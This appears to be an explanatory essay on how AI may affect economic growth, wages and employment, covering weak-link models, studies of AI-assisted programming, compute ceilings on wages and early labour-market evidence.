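By the last row, chair makers are a hundred times as productive as they were at the start, but the town's output hasn't quite doubled. Nearly everyone cuts hair. Hairdressers work as they did before, but a haircut now costs as much as 100 chairs, because they would leave to make chairs if their pay didn't keep up. The town is richer despite the "disease", since people now get about twice as many chairs and haircuts. But almost all their spending goes on haircuts, so further progress in chair-making is worth little to them.

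If automation affects mental work as it did chair-making, mental work will become very cheap, and most jobs and spending will move to work that machines still do badly, perhaps nursing or plumbing.

### Making some tasks free

Charles Jones, whose equation for research underlies many estimates of AI feedback, calls the slow tasks "weak links". The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. Cold weather made those seals brittle in 1986, and their failure destroyed the whole shuttle, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

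In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses computers as the main example of a weak-link economy. A desktop user now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but isn't 100 million times as productive. Jones notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. Average US income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Perhaps each of these inventions was needed just to keep growth from slowing.

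Jones's model with Christopher Tonetti shows how much output rises when some tasks become free. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is one half, the model reduces to a simple sum:

1 ÷ Y = a ÷ M + b ÷ R

Y is total output, M is the amount of mental work, R is the amount of everything else, and a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive market, mental work's share of total costs, s, equals the first term's share of the sum. If software makes mental work free and unlimited, the first term shrinks to zero. This multiplies the sum by 1 − s, and so multiplies output by 1 ÷ (1 − s). Output rises by about 11% if the tasks that become free made up 10% of costs, and doubles if they made up 50%.

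For an elasticity σ below one, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula:

New output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table shows the result for several cost shares.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.11 times | 1.37 times |
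| 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The first row roughly matches software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP. The third is closer to what AI might do to office work. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti consider AI doing half of that work for free. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a similar result from Jones's essay, a 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour, but describes that labour as 50% of economic inputs. The 19% fits one-third of inputs at an elasticity of 0.3, so the 50% may be a share of labour rather than of all inputs.

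These figures leave out what the people whose work has become free could produce in other jobs, because the calculation keeps the rest of the economy as it was. If everyone and everything that used to produce the free half moved to the other half and was just as productive there, R would double and output would be four times its old level instead of twice. In the town of chairs and haircuts, the entire gain came from workers changing jobs. The true gain is probably between a doubling and a quadrupling, since accountants need time to become good plumbers, and some never will.

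The choice of 0.3 has some support. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of estimates of how easily machines and workers replace each other, which puts the average at 0.3, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, such estimates are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. They also point out that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if computing is a poor substitute for everything else, because its price then falls faster than its use grows. However, all this evidence comes from machines that could do only some of the thinking.

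GDP also leaves out some of the benefits. If AI helped researchers delay cancer and Alzheimer's disease by twenty years, most people would value this far more than a 19% increase in income.

### When substitution is easy, or nothing is left to people

The table also shows how quickly the weak-link result fails as the elasticity rises. At an elasticity of 0.75, output rises eightfold instead of doubling when tasks that make up half of all costs become free. At one or above, output would have no limit even if only one task became free, because people could use ever more of it in place of the scarce ones. This is plausible for some spending, since free films at home can replace an evening at the theatre, but not for food.

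Output can also grow without limit if AI eventually does all the tasks. With an elasticity of one half, output rises tenfold when tasks that make up 90% of costs become free, and a hundredfold when that share reaches 99%, so most of the gain comes at the very end. History provides some evidence that adding tasks matters. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had kept improving their machines but never given them new tasks.

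That estimate depends on which tasks machines took over and when, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti got this information from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". In their main results, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation proceeded at half the speed in ChatGPT's data, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, and the historical case for their model becomes much weaker.

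The argument for explosive growth starts from the opposite assumption, that nothing essential is left to people. Jones and Tonetti list Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), along with Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, among the works that raise this possibility when AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Today a country can invest its income in more machines, but it can't build more workers, so extra machines eventually have nobody to run them.
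2. If AI and robots can do every job, income buys more workers as well as more machines. Doubling both doubles output, and growth no longer runs out.
3. A larger economy also pays for more research, which makes each machine more productive. Doubling the machines then more than doubles output, so growth speeds up.

The third step turns fast growth into explosive growth. In a made-up example, a fully automated economy invests 40% of its output, loses 5% of its machines to wear each year and grows steadily at 7%. If research then makes each machine 10% more productive every time the economy doubles in size, growth rises to 8.2% after one doubling and to about 26% after ten. The first doubling takes about ten years and the tenth only about three.

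This argument holds only while research keeps producing gains and nothing else becomes scarce. Conversable Economist objects that AI won't create more land or natural resources. A copper shortage, for example, would be a new weak link in a robot economy, even with no humans involved. Laws requiring a person to approve certain decisions could have the same effect.

Jones and Tonetti simulate both possibilities with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. In one version, AI continues the historical pattern of US business. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In this version, the next 75 years look almost the same whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always have to do some, because the two futures differ little until the remaining tasks become scarce.

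In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in computer manufacturing. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can do every task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income isn't a literal prediction, but the date shows how long weak links can delay an explosion even under extreme assumptions. If people must always do some of the work, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

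Small revisions change these numbers. When Jones presented the model in May 2026, about a month after that draft, growth in the fast version reached 13% by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that even this is too slow. He expects growth of at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. They disagree partly about whether the pace of automation in computer making is a fair upper limit for AI. Computer makers automated their work quickly by historical standards, but they had no machines that could learn most office jobs within a few years.

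Because of weak links, the harms from AI may also come sooner than the benefits. A hacker could do damage by using AI to disable just one link, such as the payment system, but the economy can't grow tenfold until nearly all the links are stronger.

### From more code to more software

Programming is a good place to look for weak links because AI already does much of the coding while people still do much of the other work. Three recent studies track the gains at different stages of software development.

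*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looks at a mid-sized company whose managers told developers to double their output with the help of AI. At such companies, a developer submits a change to the software as a "pull request", and a colleague normally reviews it before it goes in. The paper reports that pull requests per developer had risen to about 1.8 times their earlier level by April 2026. Over the course of the study, the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

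Those figures imply a large rise in code that no colleague has read. For every 100 changes before the mandate, about 11 were merged or abandoned without human review. After the mandate, those 100 changes became 180, and at the new rate about 58 of them would have had no human review. The company kept up mainly by letting more changes skip human review rather than by speeding up reviews. When people did review AI-written changes, the time from first human review to approval and merging was about 20% longer, perhaps partly because the changes were larger.

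So far this doesn't seem to have caused a wave of obvious mistakes. Developers made 1.8 times as many changes as before but reversed only 1.4 times as many. But counting reversals only catches faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. It would miss code that works today but is hard to modify next year. The study also covers a single company, with no similar company without the mandate for comparison, so something else at the company could have affected the results.

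People disagree about how much human review matters. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human deliberation as the bottleneck and another that wants people involved at every step because someone must be accountable. StrongDM, a software company in the first camp, forbids human review in its instructions to its agents. If StrongDM is right, the bottleneck was partly a habit that firms can remove by changing their rules, but if its critics are right, the time those firms save now will lead to problems later.

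*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses records from more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub to compare how activity changed for developers who adopted an AI tool and for similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes, or commits, by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with agents that work on their own. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%.

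The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. In their formula, at that elasticity, if the tasks that make up half the cost of producing software became free, output would rise by only 26%.

Matching helps separate the effect of AI from differences between developers, but it can't fully rule out that people adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. An agent may also commit its work more often than a person does, which could make the gap between 180% and 30% look larger than it is. Some of the extra code may have gone into private tools that are never publicly released.

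Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps on four large marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. The new apps may still be useful, as some may have replaced worse ones. But the result suggests that users' time is another weak link, since faster programming doesn't give people more hours to spend on apps.

The third study, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), covers whole firms through a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. This is the survey in which nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment, even though about 70% of firms had adopted AI. More than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which may explain much of the lack of reported effects.

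Surveys like this are useful because they cover ordinary firms as well as technology companies. But they record executives' impressions, and an executive would struggle to notice a productivity gain of half a per cent among everything else that affects a business. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* also reports answers given between November 2025 and January 2026, before several large improvements in AI agents.

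In a survey of 734 executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), firms reported some productivity gains, driven mainly by innovation and demand. Revenue from these takes time to arrive, so the gains might appear late, as economists saw with earlier technologies. Unlike firms in those earlier waves, however, the typical firm isn't investing much in new equipment, and its use of AI is shallow, mostly through subscriptions. Such a firm may have found few weak links because it hasn't yet used AI heavily for the tasks AI does well.

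### Why a worse worker can still have a job

If software becomes better than people at all mental work, people might still have mental work to do because of comparative advantage. Herbert Simon relied on this principle when he predicted more stenographers and fewer bookkeepers. The principle applies as long as computing power is scarce.

Take a law firm with a limited supply of AI agents and a long queue of work. The figures are made up.

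| | Contracts reviewed in an hour | Client calls handled in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 10 | 4 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a firm has an AI agent that can review ten contracts or handle four calls in an hour, while a person can review one contract or handle two calls. Clients pay $30 per contract, so the agent earns $300 an hour reviewing them. Moving it to calls would lose the firm that $300, or $75 per call. The firm therefore gains by keeping the agent on contracts and hiring a person to handle calls at any wage below $150 an hour. That person could earn only $30 an hour by reviewing contracts.

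The person's job depends on the agent having more valuable work to do. Suppose the firm can now rent as many agents as it likes for $10 an hour. It finishes the backlog of contracts and puts agents on calls too, at $2.50 a call. The most it would pay a person falls from $150 an hour to $5. Comparative advantage still applies, and the firm would be willing to hire at that wage, but nobody in a rich country could live on it.

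Better agents have a similar effect even if computing power stays scarce. If an hour of the agent's time is still worth $300 but the agent handles 40 calls in that hour, each call costs the firm $7.50, and the person's maximum wage is $15.

### Compute sets the ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, turns this into a general result about an economy with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In such an economy:

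Highest wage = compute needed to do the person's work × price of compute

At the law firm, an agent needs half an hour for telephone work that takes a person an hour, and an hour of the agent's time is worth $300. The firm would therefore pay a person at most $150 an hour for this work. The price of compute here is its opportunity cost, or what it would earn in its best other use. This can be much more than the cost of chips and electricity when chips are scarce.

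Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential to continued growth, and supplementary work, which the economy can grow without expanding. Bottleneck work might include generating power or doing research, and live theatre might be supplementary. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows in line with computing power, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero.

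This is consistent with the weak-link model. Jones predicts slow growth because he expects some essential tasks to remain hard to automate for decades, while Restrepo describes what happens once all of them can be automated. Until then, weak links can be very good for workers, because the scarce tasks command a high price, as the haircuts did, and the people who can do them are paid well.

Total pay can rise even if labour's share of GDP shrinks. If that share fell from 60% to 1.2% while output grew a hundredfold, total pay would double. Whether an individual's wage rises or falls depends on how much compute it takes to replace that person and how valuable that compute is elsewhere. Even people who are paid more than today could earn very little compared with the owners of the chips.

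In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the common comparison between AI's relationship to us and ours to ants. Even a vastly superior AI might find it worthwhile to trade with us, the argument goes, because it would have better things to do than every small job. But people don't trade much with ants, partly because explaining the job would take longer than doing it. Similarly, an office might find that briefing and checking a human assistant costs more than the compute the assistant saves, and Restrepo's ceiling doesn't include that extra cost.

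The ceiling also applies only to work that compute can reproduce. Some customers may want a human musician, carer or priest because the person is part of what they are paying for. Wages also aren't the only source of income. Jones notes that a world transformed by AI would be extremely rich, so it could afford generous redistribution. Governments might not choose to redistribute, however.

### Radiologists, drivers and the last 10%

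Before AI can do everything, its effect on a job depends on how much of the job it takes over. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and Jones says they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, so a tool that does it leaves them more time for the rest. Jones contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose wages he expects to fall if self-driving cars take over the whole job.

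However, partial automation doesn't guarantee more jobs. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% could expand to fill the day. But lawyers, for example, might equally end up with less work, and the country with fewer lawyers.

Whether cheaper mental work leads to more jobs or fewer depends largely on how much more of it customers want when the price falls. If AI does 90% of the work on each case, a lawyer can handle ten times as many. Law firms then need 50% more lawyers if lower prices bring in 15 times as many cases, but 70% fewer if they bring in only three times as many. Many people currently go without a lawyer because of the cost, which makes growth in legal jobs more likely. Job losses are more likely in tax preparation, because few companies would want ten times as many tax returns.

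### Employment so far

The clearest sign of harm is among young people starting out in the jobs most exposed to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their update begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they don't see this as the start of a general collapse in employment.

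The gap in employment between two groups isn't the same as the share of jobs lost. If employment fell by 12% in one group and grew by 9% in the other, the first group's employment would have fallen by 19% relative to the second's. Part of the gap could also have causes other than AI, such as firms hiring too many programmers during the pandemic. But we would expect AI to affect beginners first, because they tend to do the well-specified tasks that AI handles best.

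Surveys of employers suggest much smaller effects, if any. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no change in employment. The two results are compatible. If young people in exposed jobs make up 3% of a company's staff, a 19% fall in their number reduces the total by less than 0.6%. Few executives would notice a change that small, even if graduates found it harder to get a first job.

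The same executives expect more change in the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise output at their firms by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the 1.4% productivity gain they expect would come from employing fewer people. But employees in the survey expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%. Companies in Baslandze's survey, like the executives, expect small overall declines in employment. Larger companies are more inclined to cut routine clerical jobs, and smaller ones to add technical jobs.

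These forecasts assume fairly gradual change. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030: modest, substantial and extreme. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and hardly affects unemployment. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with a stake in the subject, though Jones is not known for exaggerating AI's effect on growth. In the model, workers who lose their jobs to AI have to look for work in other occupations, so unemployment depends on how fast AI takes over tasks as well as how many. If AI displaces 10% of workers over twenty years, many can retire or retrain and new graduates can choose other careers, but if that happens in two years, far more displaced workers will be looking for jobs at the same time.
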